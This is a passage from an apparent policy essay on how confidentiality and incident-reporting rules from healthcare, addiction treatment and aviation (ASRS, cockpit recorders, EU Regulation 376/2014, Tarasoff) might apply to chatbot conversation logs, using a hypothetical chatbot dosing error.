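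These reports can help reveal a new danger, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because many cases go unreported and the FDA often doesn't know how many people used the product. They could also leave out the chatbot's part in the methotrexate case. A low blood count is a known effect of the drug, so the 15-day rule wouldn't apply. If the drug company knew about the case, it would include it in a routine periodic report, which might not mention where the patient got the wrong dose.

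### Protecting the analysis but not the chart

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals analyse their mistakes without plaintiffs reading the analysis. Hospitals can voluntarily send safety reports to patient safety organizations, outside bodies that usually collect and analyse reports from several hospitals. The protected material, defined in *§ 299b–21* of the U.S. Code, includes reports, staff statements and root cause analyses that a hospital prepares for one of these organizations and sends to it.

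*§ 299b–22* of the U.S. Code bars plaintiffs from demanding this material or using it as evidence, and journalists from getting it through freedom of information laws. Prosecutors can use it only if a judge has read it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital may show the material to the FDA, and may volunteer it to police if the hospital reasonably believes they need it to enforce the criminal law. The protection usually survives such disclosures and binds whoever receives the material. The Act sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for knowingly or recklessly disclosing identifiable material, and bars hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

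This protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. The hospital must still make any reports that other laws require. Suppose a nurse had given the woman methotrexate every day instead of once a week. The woman could use her chart in court to prove each dose, but she couldn't get the hospital's later analysis of why the nurse had misread the prescription. A chatbot law could make the same division by keeping the provider's root cause analysis out of court while letting the user rely on her chat log.

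In England, the law protects the files of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. The body investigates incidents to make care safer and doesn't assess blame or liability in its reports. The Act generally forbids it to disclose "protected material", which covers almost everything not already public that it holds about an incident for its investigations. But it may disclose what is needed to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. A court can still obtain the hospital's own copy of the patient's notes in the usual way.

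Anyone else who wants the protected material has to persuade the High Court. The judge must weigh the interests of justice against the harm to safety, including the chance that disclosure would deter people from talking to investigators in future. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar balancing test for therapy, but English law requires the judge to consider this deterrent effect. That should make disclosure rare, though a nurse deciding whether to talk still can't be sure that what they say will stay confidential.

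The separation between investigators and regulators also depends on whether the government keeps them in different organisations. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving the investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Even with strict rules inside the merged organisation, healthcare staff might find it harder to trust that their interviews would stay with the investigators.

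### Barring the use of records against patients

American law restricts the use of addiction-treatment records more tightly than the use of most medical records. In the early 1970s Congress feared that people would avoid treatment if their records could lead to prosecution. The resulting rules cover programmes that receive federal assistance, a broad category. Nobody may use the records against a patient in criminal, civil, administrative or legislative proceedings without her consent or a special court order. The ban also applies when someone other than the programme holds the records.

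A judge can authorise the use of a treatment programme's records to prosecute a patient only for an extremely serious crime, such as homicide, rape or armed robbery. The judge must also find that the records are likely to help the case substantially, that other ways of getting the information are unavailable or ineffective, and that the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient and to treatment. Auditors can inspect the records too, and may use what they find to evaluate the programme but not to take action against its patients.

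If the woman had talked about her drinking at an addiction clinic that these rules cover, her husband's lawyer couldn't get the notes for a custody hearing just by demanding them, and a judge could order their disclosure only in narrow circumstances. She has no comparable protection when she tells a chatbot the same thing.

The fear that permitted uses will keep expanding has some basis in the history of these rules. In 2020 Congress made it easier to share addiction records for treatment, payment and health care operations, after people had relied on the old rules. But it also strengthened the protection that mattered most to many patients, by extending the ban on using the records against them from criminal cases to civil and administrative ones. This is mildly encouraging for use restrictions on chat logs, though addiction patients have advocates in Congress and chatbot users might not.

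### How much harm hospitals miss

Staff may not report harm even when the rules allow it. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, estimated that hospitals' systems had recorded only 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff hadn't recognised 61% of the events as reportable, and hadn't reported the other 25% even though they commonly reported events of that kind.

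The office repeated the study for Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers examined the medical records of 770 patients and found 299 harmful events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events and had recorded only 94, or 35%. They had missed 49%, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the remaining 16% were unclear. The figures suggest an improvement since 2012, but the two studies aren't fully comparable because the later one also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports.

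TechTarget reports that staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Another common explanation was that staff couldn't tell the event from the patient's underlying disease. These are the hospitals' own explanations, and staff might be reluctant to admit they feared blame. Still, patient confidentiality doesn't appear to have been the main obstacle. The methotrexate case could easily be missed for the same reason if a doctor recorded the low blood count as a side effect and never asked why the woman had taken the drug daily.

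HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements after even fewer. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they reported only five. The events they didn't report to states included two that had contributed to patients' deaths. Fifteen is a small sample, but the hospitals already knew about these events, so failure to detect them doesn't explain the missing reports. Some staff had misunderstood the reporting criteria, and others couldn't say whether anyone had made the report.

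Voluntary reporting was rarer still. Hospitals told outside bodies about only seven of the 79 events they didn't have to report. That count excludes reports to patient safety organizations because the 2005 Act protects them. The privilege therefore limited what the government's own inspectors could say about whether the system worked.

The Act seems to help some hospitals. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent later incidents. But these are the hospitals' own judgements, and HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme's national promise "remains unfulfilled" after 20 years. In 2022 only three organizations sent data to the national database, which received about 200,000 reports. One organization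 told the inspectors that it alone collected 500,000 a year.

Some hospitals still don't trust the privilege. State courts have interpreted it in different ways, and state inspectors have sometimes asked for protected material. Experts at a patient advocacy group worried instead that hospitals might report an incident to one of these organizations solely to hide it from the family. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens. It interviewed only five organizations and four hospitals, along with officials and outside experts, so its findings illustrate possible problems but are weaker evidence of how common they are.

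The Act also gives patients and their families no role, and most of the five organizations didn't accept reports from patients. An AI reporting system shouldn't exclude users this way, since the user may be the only person who knows what happened after the conversation.

### Which rules would work for chatbots

Clinicians owe patients professional duties and usually meet them, while chatbot providers normally do neither. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that AI companies have no professional duty of confidentiality and that automated systems typically screen conversations first. Robbins adds that a chatbot can't exercise clinical judgement or intervene in an emergency.

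Rules that rely on a clinician's judgement transfer badly to chatbots. A therapist who hears a threat can ask what the patient means, compare it with months of earlier sessions and arrange urgent care. A reviewer at a chatbot provider may have only a few alarming paragraphs. The exception to confidentiality for serious threats would therefore need different safeguards for chatbots. The psychotherapist privilege also has a weaker basis when no licensed professional is involved. Even a statute imposing confidentiality couldn't give the provider's reviewers a clinician's knowledge of the patient.

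The FDA's reporting rules for medical devices would transfer to chatbots much better because they already bind companies that never meet the patient. A chatbot provider is more like a device manufacturer than a doctor because it designs the product, learns about most injuries from other people and can correct a fault for everyone at once. Lawmakers could copy the short deadlines, the coded patient details and the rule that a report is not an admission. But a deadline that starts when the company learns of an injury gives it a reason to avoid finding out. Device law reduces this problem by requiring manufacturers to look into complaints and hospitals to report separately. A chatbot law would also need to require companies to look into complaints and someone outside the company to report.

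HIPAA lets a hospital tell a manufacturer about a side effect without the patient's permission, but only if the FDA regulates the product, and it usually doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots. The hospital therefore couldn't use this exception to send the chatbot company identifiable details of the woman's overdose. Legislators could fix this by authorising a public health agency to collect reports of injuries involving AI, since HIPAA already lets hospitals report to such agencies.

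The 2005 Act's division between analysis and original record doesn't depend on a professional relationship, so it should also work for chatbots as long as the original record exists. Hospitals have to keep charts, but a chatbot provider may keep no log at all. If the provider's analysis were privileged and there was no log, an injured user could be left with no evidence. It would be fair to grant the privilege only if the provider keeps the conversation or gives the user a signed copy.

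The addiction-record rule could also work for chatbots, with one change. It applies to records from particular treatment programmes, but a chatbot conversation can move from alcohol to a spreadsheet and back. Sorting conversations by subject would raise Scalia's objection about social workers. A chatbot law could avoid this problem by applying the ban to every copy of a conversation that a regulator, auditor or researcher receives, whatever its subject. They could use the copy to examine the provider but not to build a case against the user.

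The inspectors' results also strengthen the case for letting auditors read random samples of chat logs. The inspectors found the missing incidents by reading a random sample of patients' records instead of relying on what the hospitals had noticed, and HIPAA's oversight exception allows this without each patient's permission. But a hospital chart usually records both the treatment and what happened to the patient, while a chat log often ends before anyone gets hurt. Auditors would therefore also need hospital records or follow-up with users.

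## How aviation combines confidential reports with mandatory ones

An airline can't overlook a crash the way a hospital can overlook a harmed patient. Near misses are harder to count, because often only the crew knows how close they came. American aviation therefore requires operators to report accidents and lets staff report lesser events in confidence, with some protection from punishment.

Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident, which broadly means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. They must also immediately report certain other events, such as a fire in flight. The first notice can be brief because investigators may ask for follow-up reports, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and any recordings until the investigators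 take over. The NTSB can't write safety rules or fine anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both and also runs air traffic control, so if it investigated crashes by itself, it would sometimes be judging its own controllers.

Aviation's confidential reporting grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain (NASA, 2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

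The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Its analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

### From a pilot's mistake to a public record

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a report from a private pilot who was flying up the California coast and called controllers at least four times without an answer. The pilot descended to stay beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey, turned to follow the shoreline, and strayed half a mile into the airspace for about a minute.

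The pilot files a report like this on a form, either online or by post. A strip at the top identifies the pilot, and the rest describes what happened. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They look for crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover, and for urgent dangers. If they find such a danger, they remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can fix it.

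An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. The analysts then combine reports of the same event, classify what went wrong, and delete anything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as a receipt, keeps no copy of it, and destroys the original report. The finished record goes into a database that anyone can search. Fewer than 20% of reports are added to the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, though NASA keeps a broad classification of all of them.

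The published Monterey report still gives the place, altitude and radio frequency, which matter because the pilot blamed poor radio reception south of Carmel and wanted a new transceiver there. In the same issue, a report of a small plane and a Boeing 747 passing 400 to 500 feet apart replaces the airport's name with "ZZZ". The Monterey pilot's plane was broadcasting its position, so somebody with flight-tracking records and a rough date could probably identify the pilot. That risk is tolerable when the FAA is barred from using the report to punish the pilot, but less so for a chat log, because no such rule stops a user's neighbours from using what they learn against the user.

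ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976, including 106,087 in 2023 and 11,992 in June 2026. Nearly half of the June reports came from airline and air taxi pilots. Like reports of drug side effects, ASRS reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is, and NASA doesn't verify them.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem either, but it issues alerts, including 35 in June, and some of them work. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

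NASA itself says the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is unknowable. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) credits ASRS with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved in that time. The particular hazards that ASRS brought to light are better evidence of its value.

### What the pilot gets in return

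FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two promises. The first is that the FAA will not seek the pilot's report or use it in enforcement, and a federal regulation also bans that use. The second covers cases the FAA can open without the report, for example if the Monterey controllers saw the plane on radar and told the FAA themselves. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence.

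This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it. The pilot proves this with the returned strip, so NASA doesn't have to keep a list of who has reported.

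Neither promise covers reports of accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to submit these to ASRS, and if it receives any, it forwards them with the names attached. Accident reports go to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports go to the Justice Department and the FAA. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot or a passenger from suing.

The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took it over. The FAA's account is plausible, though self-reported, because NASA has usually destroyed the names before anyone could steal or demand them. This record is some of the best evidence that an agency can keep a promise of confidentiality for decades.

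NASA can safely destroy the original report because other evidence, such as radar tracks, usually survives. A chatbot regulator could safely destroy its copy of a log only if the provider or the woman kept a copy.

### The cockpit voice recorder

The cockpit voice recorder is aviation's closest parallel to a chat log. It records everything the pilots say, including conversation unrelated to flying, so that investigators can listen after an accident.

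The present US limits stem from the crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 in 1988. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* recounts that shortly before take-off, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and said they should get it on the recorder in case they crashed. They crashed moments later after failing to set the wing flaps and slats properly. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress banned such releases. But the joking was relevant, since the NTSB listed poor cockpit discipline among the causes. The same difficulty arises with the woman's passage about her husband, which is private but would be relevant if it made the chatbot lose track of her drug.

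Investigators hear the full cockpit recording, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars the NTSB from publishing any of the audio. It requires the NTSB to publish whatever parts of the transcript the agency considers relevant to the accident. The NTSB may also publish a company's trade secrets to protect health and safety. It must normally let the company comment first, but can skip that step if the delay would be dangerous. A chatbot investigator could use a similar power when a provider claims that its filters are secret.

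Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, plaintiffs can get the recording only if a judge listens to it in private and decides that they can't have a fair trial with the transcript alone. A protective order must then limit the recording to that case and to people who need it. Any part that becomes evidence must stay under seal.

This is a useful compromise between a privilege and the case-by-case discretion that Robbins prefers for chat logs. If it applied to the woman's log, her husband's lawyer would have to show that a fair custody hearing was impossible without her questions about drinking. The lawyer might succeed, but that would be harder than showing the questions were relevant.

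The same law bars the use of any part of the NTSB's accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. NTSB regulations apply this bar only to the report in which the Board determines the probable cause, so plaintiffs can use the investigators' separate factual reports. Victims' families can sue, but they have to prove the cause themselves. Similarly, plaintiffs suing a hospital can use the patient's chart but not the hospital's safety analyses.

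These protections failed in an unexpected way in May 2026. The NTSB was investigating the crash of UPS Flight 2976, which had killed 15 people in Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November. It had tried to identify a ringing sound on the recording and published spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. An engineer, Scott Manley, suggested online that people could turn the pictures back into audio. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI tools. He kept the result to himself, but other people posted the audio they had recreated.

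NTSB's *Docket Status* acknowledges that people reconstructed approximations of the audio from images the agency had published. The NTSB took its entire public collection of investigation files offline while it looked for similar problems. By 30 May it had restored most of the files, but 41 were still under review, according to WNYC. The agency had obeyed the ban as it understood it, and the images seemed harmless until the tools improved. Anyone who publishes material derived from chat logs runs the same risk, and taking the material down later doesn't remove copies that others have made.

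Recorders can also keep too little. American airliners have generally carried recorders that overwrite the audio after two hours. In July 2017 an Airbus A320 at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* cites this as a case where overwritten audio hindered an investigation, and repeats the agency's call for longer recordings. In 2024 Congress required a move to 25 hours. Most chat logs are kept far longer than that, but they may also be needed much later. Investigators usually know about a serious flying incident within a day, while the methotrexate patient took nine days to reach hospital, and a regulator might not hear about her for months.

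Outside the United States, countries weigh similar interests under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Under the annex, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents and incidents. Countries may use investigators' records, including cockpit recordings and witness statements, for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations.

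When somebody wants a record for a court case, the authority must first be satisfied that the court can't determine an important fact without it. It then considers why the record exists, what the requester would do with it, whether the people concerned consent, and whether de-identification or limits on further disclosure would reduce the harm. It also considers any evidence of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The authority is often a court, and countries can notify ICAO that their law differs, so a pilot can't be sure in advance who will hear the recording.

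Most of these factors would suit a request for a chat log, but the annex focuses on harm to future investigations. If the woman's questions about drinking became evidence in a custody case, she would lose a great deal, but future investigations might suffer little because she wasn't talking to investigators. A version for chatbots would need to count harm to the user for its own sake.

### Europe's combination of duty and protection

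In the United States, a pilot can usually choose whether to tell ASRS about a minor mistake. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 has made many such reports compulsory since November 2015, and it protects the people who make them. It covers pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff.

Suppose a controller clears a plane to cross a runway while another is taking off, and the planes miss each other. The controller must report this within 72 hours, normally to her employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must analyse the event and send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of her report. Her name must never enter the national database. Staff can also report lesser hazards voluntarily, with the same protection.

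Under the regulation's "just culture" approach, staff should not be punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. The controller's employer may not penalise her for what she reported. The state may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that it learned about only from the report. Information in the report can't count against her, or anyone else mentioned in it, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.

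Someone who reports a near miss loses her protection if she acted wilfully. She also loses it if she showed a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk, along with a profound failure of professional responsibility, and caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may be able to charge her. EU member states may choose to extend the ban on using reports to civil and criminal cases. Any protection that depends on the authority learning of the near miss only from her report wouldn't apply if the authority also saw it on radar.

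Because the duty to report comes with protection, someone who makes a mistake has less reason to hide it, though the EU regulation can't guarantee that they will report it. Denmark gave staff legal protection before the EU rules existed, and it received more reports afterward. Combining a duty to report with protection would also avoid one weakness of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is voluntary.

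The regulation's confidentiality also limits what journalists can obtain. The Dutch broadcaster RTL asked its government for information about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the confidentiality covers all the information national aviation authorities hold about such events, and that neither the public nor the press has a right of access to it. Authorities still publish yearly reviews with combined, anonymous data. A chatbot law that copied this rule in full would protect users, but it would also let a regulator keep a provider's repeated failures secret.

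### The Cali and Lexington rulings

Many American airlines also run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. The FAA describes them as partnerships between the agency, the airline and usually a labour union that respond to problems with corrective action instead of discipline. The airline keeps the reports, so plaintiffs can ask for them after a crash. Two federal courts disagreed about whether the airline must hand them over.

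American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The airline refused to give the victims' families reports from its safety programme. In 1997 a federal court in Florida sided with the airline and recognised a qualified privilege, meaning that plaintiffs could get the reports only by showing a strong enough need for them. The court relied on *Jaffee*, the psychotherapy case, and reasoned that pilots would stop volunteering reports of their mistakes if plaintiffs could read them.

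Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. When the families asked for Comair's safety reports, a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline to produce them. The court reasoned that Congress had already considered how to protect voluntary safety reports and had restricted what the FAA could release, but had not created a privilege that would let airlines withhold the reports from plaintiffs. The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning to deny a privilege for academic peer review.

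The court in the Lexington case had the better argument about what Congress had done. FAA's *14CFR Part193* (2022) quotes a House committee's reasons for the 1996 law. The committee thought people would be reluctant to share information that might be "incomplete, unreliable, and quite sensitive" if the public could read it. It added that the public would lose nothing, because it didn't have the information anyway. Both reasons concern publication, so they don't explain why a victim's family shouldn't see the reports under a protective order.

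The disagreement remains because neither decision binds other courts. In 2012, Congress strengthened the limits on what the FAA may release but again didn't give airlines a general privilege in lawsuits. The FAA is still adding its own protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups.

If an engineer at the provider had filed an internal report about the dosing error a month before the woman's overdose, that report would be her best evidence that the company knew. She might not get it under the Cali approach, but she probably would under the Lexington approach. Legislators could let her have the report without the engineer's name, which would give the engineer less reason to keep quiet, though the company might still discourage staff from writing such reports. Whatever legislators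 decide, they should put it in the statute, because two courts that both considered pilots' candour reached opposite results.

### Engineers are more like pilots than users are

ASRS and the European rules mainly protect professionals who report their own mistakes or their colleagues'. In the methotrexate case, that professional is the engineer who noticed the dosing error. A patient like the woman in hospital usually isn't the one reporting, and if the chatbot gave the wrong dose, she isn't at fault either.

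Aviation's record therefore gives good support for letting provider staff report confidentially to a body that neither regulates the company nor works for it. But the FAA's waiver wouldn't help the engineer much, because she has no licence to lose and fears her employer more than a regulator. The European ban on penalties by employers fits her better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm from AI. California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff, but mostly when they warn about catastrophic risks or breaches of that law, so it might not cover a dosing error.

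Removing her name would also protect her less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots fly into Los Angeles, but perhaps six people know how a particular medical filter works. Her manager could guess from the report's contents who had written it, so her protection would have to come mainly from the ban on retaliation.

The exclusion of accidents needs changing too. A pilot nearly always knows whether there has been an accident, but the engineer can't know whether somebody has already taken the wrong dose. Under ASRS's rule, she could lose her protection because of an overdose she had never heard of. A chatbot law should protect her report whether or not anyone has been hurt, and separately require the company to report injuries it knows about.

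An AI company is a poor match for the pilot in this comparison, but some AI proposals protect companies too. Gupta and colleagues want regulators to share reports of AI failures in financial markets, but with dates removed and trading volumes replaced by percentages, to protect confidential business information. Early news of a trading failure could start a panic, which gives them a reason for withholding details that doesn't apply in aviation. Nor does it apply to a dosing error, where early news could save someone's life.

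For users, the rules on cockpit recordings are a much better model than ASRS. They protect pilots' private speech even when the pilots' own mistakes may have killed people, so it would be hard to justify giving less protection to a patient who followed a chatbot's bad advice. The patient arguably needs more protection, because a chat log may hold years of conversation typed at home, while a cockpit recording holds hours of conversation between pilots who are at work and know they are being recorded.

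But the same rules let investigators hear the whole recording without asking the pilots. That supports giving an independent investigator the woman's full log after a serious injury and publishing only the relevant parts, but not letting auditors read random conversations in which nothing is known to have gone wrong. Airlines do study routine flights through a programme that the FAA calls Flight Operational Quality Assurance, but it uses digital flight data, such as speed and altitude, not what the pilots said. HIPAA's oversight exception is a closer precedent for auditing random conversations.

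Users can also report incidents themselves. If the woman complains to a regulator and attaches her log, which includes her questions about drinking, she is volunteering safety information much as a pilot does. A waiver would not help her, because she faces no fine from the regulator. She would benefit greatly from a ban on using her report against her in the custody case, but the European regulation leaves that kind of civil protection to each country.

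## Whether confidentiality makes people more candid

Aviation protects people who report incidents on the assumption that they report more when they have less to fear. Altman makes a similar assumption about people who confide in a chatbot when he argues for an AI privilege. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. The evidence for the second comes mostly from therapy and from small studies, few of which measure how a change in the rules would affect candor.

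### Denmark's aviation reports

Before 2001, a Danish air traffic controller who reported a mistake risked prosecution, and journalists could ask for the report. That year the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, barred the authorities from disclosing reports, and stopped prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the protection applies only to reports filed within 72 hours, and it excludes accidents, sabotage and negligence due to substance abuse. Breaching the confidentiality is an offence.

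Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. Candour increased less than those totals suggest. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports covered kinds of event that controllers had not reported before, some of them minor.

Even the threefold rise may not be due to confidentiality. The same law introduced fines for failing to report. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers, set up a new investigation department and began telling people what their reports had led to. Pilots, who were already in the habit of reporting, filed a little over 75% more reports, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The increase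 does seem to have lasted. The authority received 3,617 reports from the whole industry in 2002, and averaged about 3,700 a year from the start of the system to March 2007.

An earlier episode is better evidence about the effect of confidentiality alone. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its reports. Christensen (2007) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, and he mentions no other change in the rules at the time. Christensen worked for the authority, which had wanted the new law, and his slides give no counts for those years. Still, this is decent evidence that a public breach of confidentiality can lead people who used to report to stop.

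The studies of American hospitals don't offer a comparable test. Government inspectors compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' charts but did not measure whether staff reported more after the 2005 Act protected their reports.

The Danish figures are encouraging for the engineer who noticed the dosing error, but they say little about what users would tell a chatbot.

### The duty to warn and the homicide rate

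Therapy is a closer comparison, because the law changed what therapists had to do with patients' secrets. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, but neither he nor the police warned Tarasoff. Poddar stopped seeing the therapist and killed Tarasoff about two months later.

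Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to warn people their patients endanger. In 1976, after rehearing the case, it replaced this with a broader duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which might mean warning her, telling the police or taking other steps. Most states later adopted some version of the duty. Others permit therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it, and a few give no guidance.

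Critics of the duty predicted that patients would stop talking about violence or stop seeing therapists. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested whether the duty led to more homicides. His dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), contains an earlier version of the study and explains the method. He compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, using data from 1981 to 2003, and adjusted for national trends, state trends, unemployment, policing, drug use and other factors. States that required therapists to act had about 5% more homicides than they otherwise would have had. States that only permitted therapists to act showed no significant change, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out harm.

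Edwards also checked whether the laws had simply coincided with rising crime. The laws did not consistently predict car theft, larceny, robbery or manslaughter, as he would expect if they affected only planned killings. The estimated effect was larger when he left out killings by strangers, since a patient would be less likely to name a stranger to a therapist as a potential victim.

The result is still hard to accept at face value. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by about half to increase the total by 5%. The relevant group may be larger, because the duty could also affect people who avoid treatment because of it, but an effect of that size would still require many potential killers to know about the law, or their therapists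 to act very differently because of it.

Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, give two more reasons for caution, though they weren't criticising the homicide study. Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while another survey counted 27, partly because Edwards included states whose courts had only suggested they would impose one. And 76% of psychologists in one survey misidentified their own state's law, with many believing their duty was broader than it was. If such misunderstandings led therapists in different states to behave alike, a real effect of the law would be harder to detect, and an effect as large as the one Edwards found would be surprising.

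The estimate was also higher, at 9%, in a draft of the same study, which Behar (2010) described in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*. Economists have since shown that the study's method can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows over the years. The analysis is worth repeating with newer methods before anyone treats 5% as the increase in homicides caused by a duty to warn victims.

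Even if the figure is right, it may have little to do with candour. Edwards can't separate the effect of patients keeping quiet from the effect of therapists turning dangerous patients away to avoid being sued. The second effect would have no bearing on what people type to a chatbot.

Surveys of therapists suggest some loss of candour. Edwards cites one from 1978 in which 25% said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and one from 1993 in which 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. He warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits. Perhaps more usefully, Johnson and colleagues' review reports that therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand said it had helped the relationship or made no difference, while warnings they hadn't discussed damaged it.

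### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Some patients who hid suicidal thoughts have explained why. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues (2019) searched a Washington health system's records for people who had denied suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They interviewed 26 of the 42 eligible adults. Some said they had not been suicidal when they filled in the form. Others had hidden their suicidal thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington (2019), where the researchers work.

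These interviews make the fear credible but can't show how common it is. Everyone in the study had survived a suicide attempt, and the study had no comparison group of patients who were offered more confidentiality.

Another study, *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, collected short written answers from 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. The paper reports that nearly half would be more honest only if that threat were reduced, and adds that clients may have exaggerated ideas of what disclosure would lead to. If so, explaining exactly what triggers an intervention could make some people more candid without any change in the rules.

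Larger surveys suggest that concern about confidentiality is only one reason people withhold information. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers about 4,500 American adults in two online samples. Around 37% of those who had been suicidal had withheld it from a clinician. Among people who had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault, the most common reason was embarrassment, which more than 70% mentioned. Young people may worry more about confidentiality. In *Non-disclosing youth*, the most common of the listed reasons for not disclosing suicidal thoughts was doubt that a mental health professional would keep the information private, though only 26% of participants chose it.

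A privilege for chatbot conversations would keep them out of court, but these patients mostly feared a clinician's judgement or being hospitalised. People who fear embarrassment may already find a chatbot easier to talk to, regardless of the law. If they fear intervention instead, they would care much more about whether the provider calls the police than about whether the conversation could be used in court.

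### What people tell a machine

Some evidence suggests that people tell machines more than they tell other people. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later.

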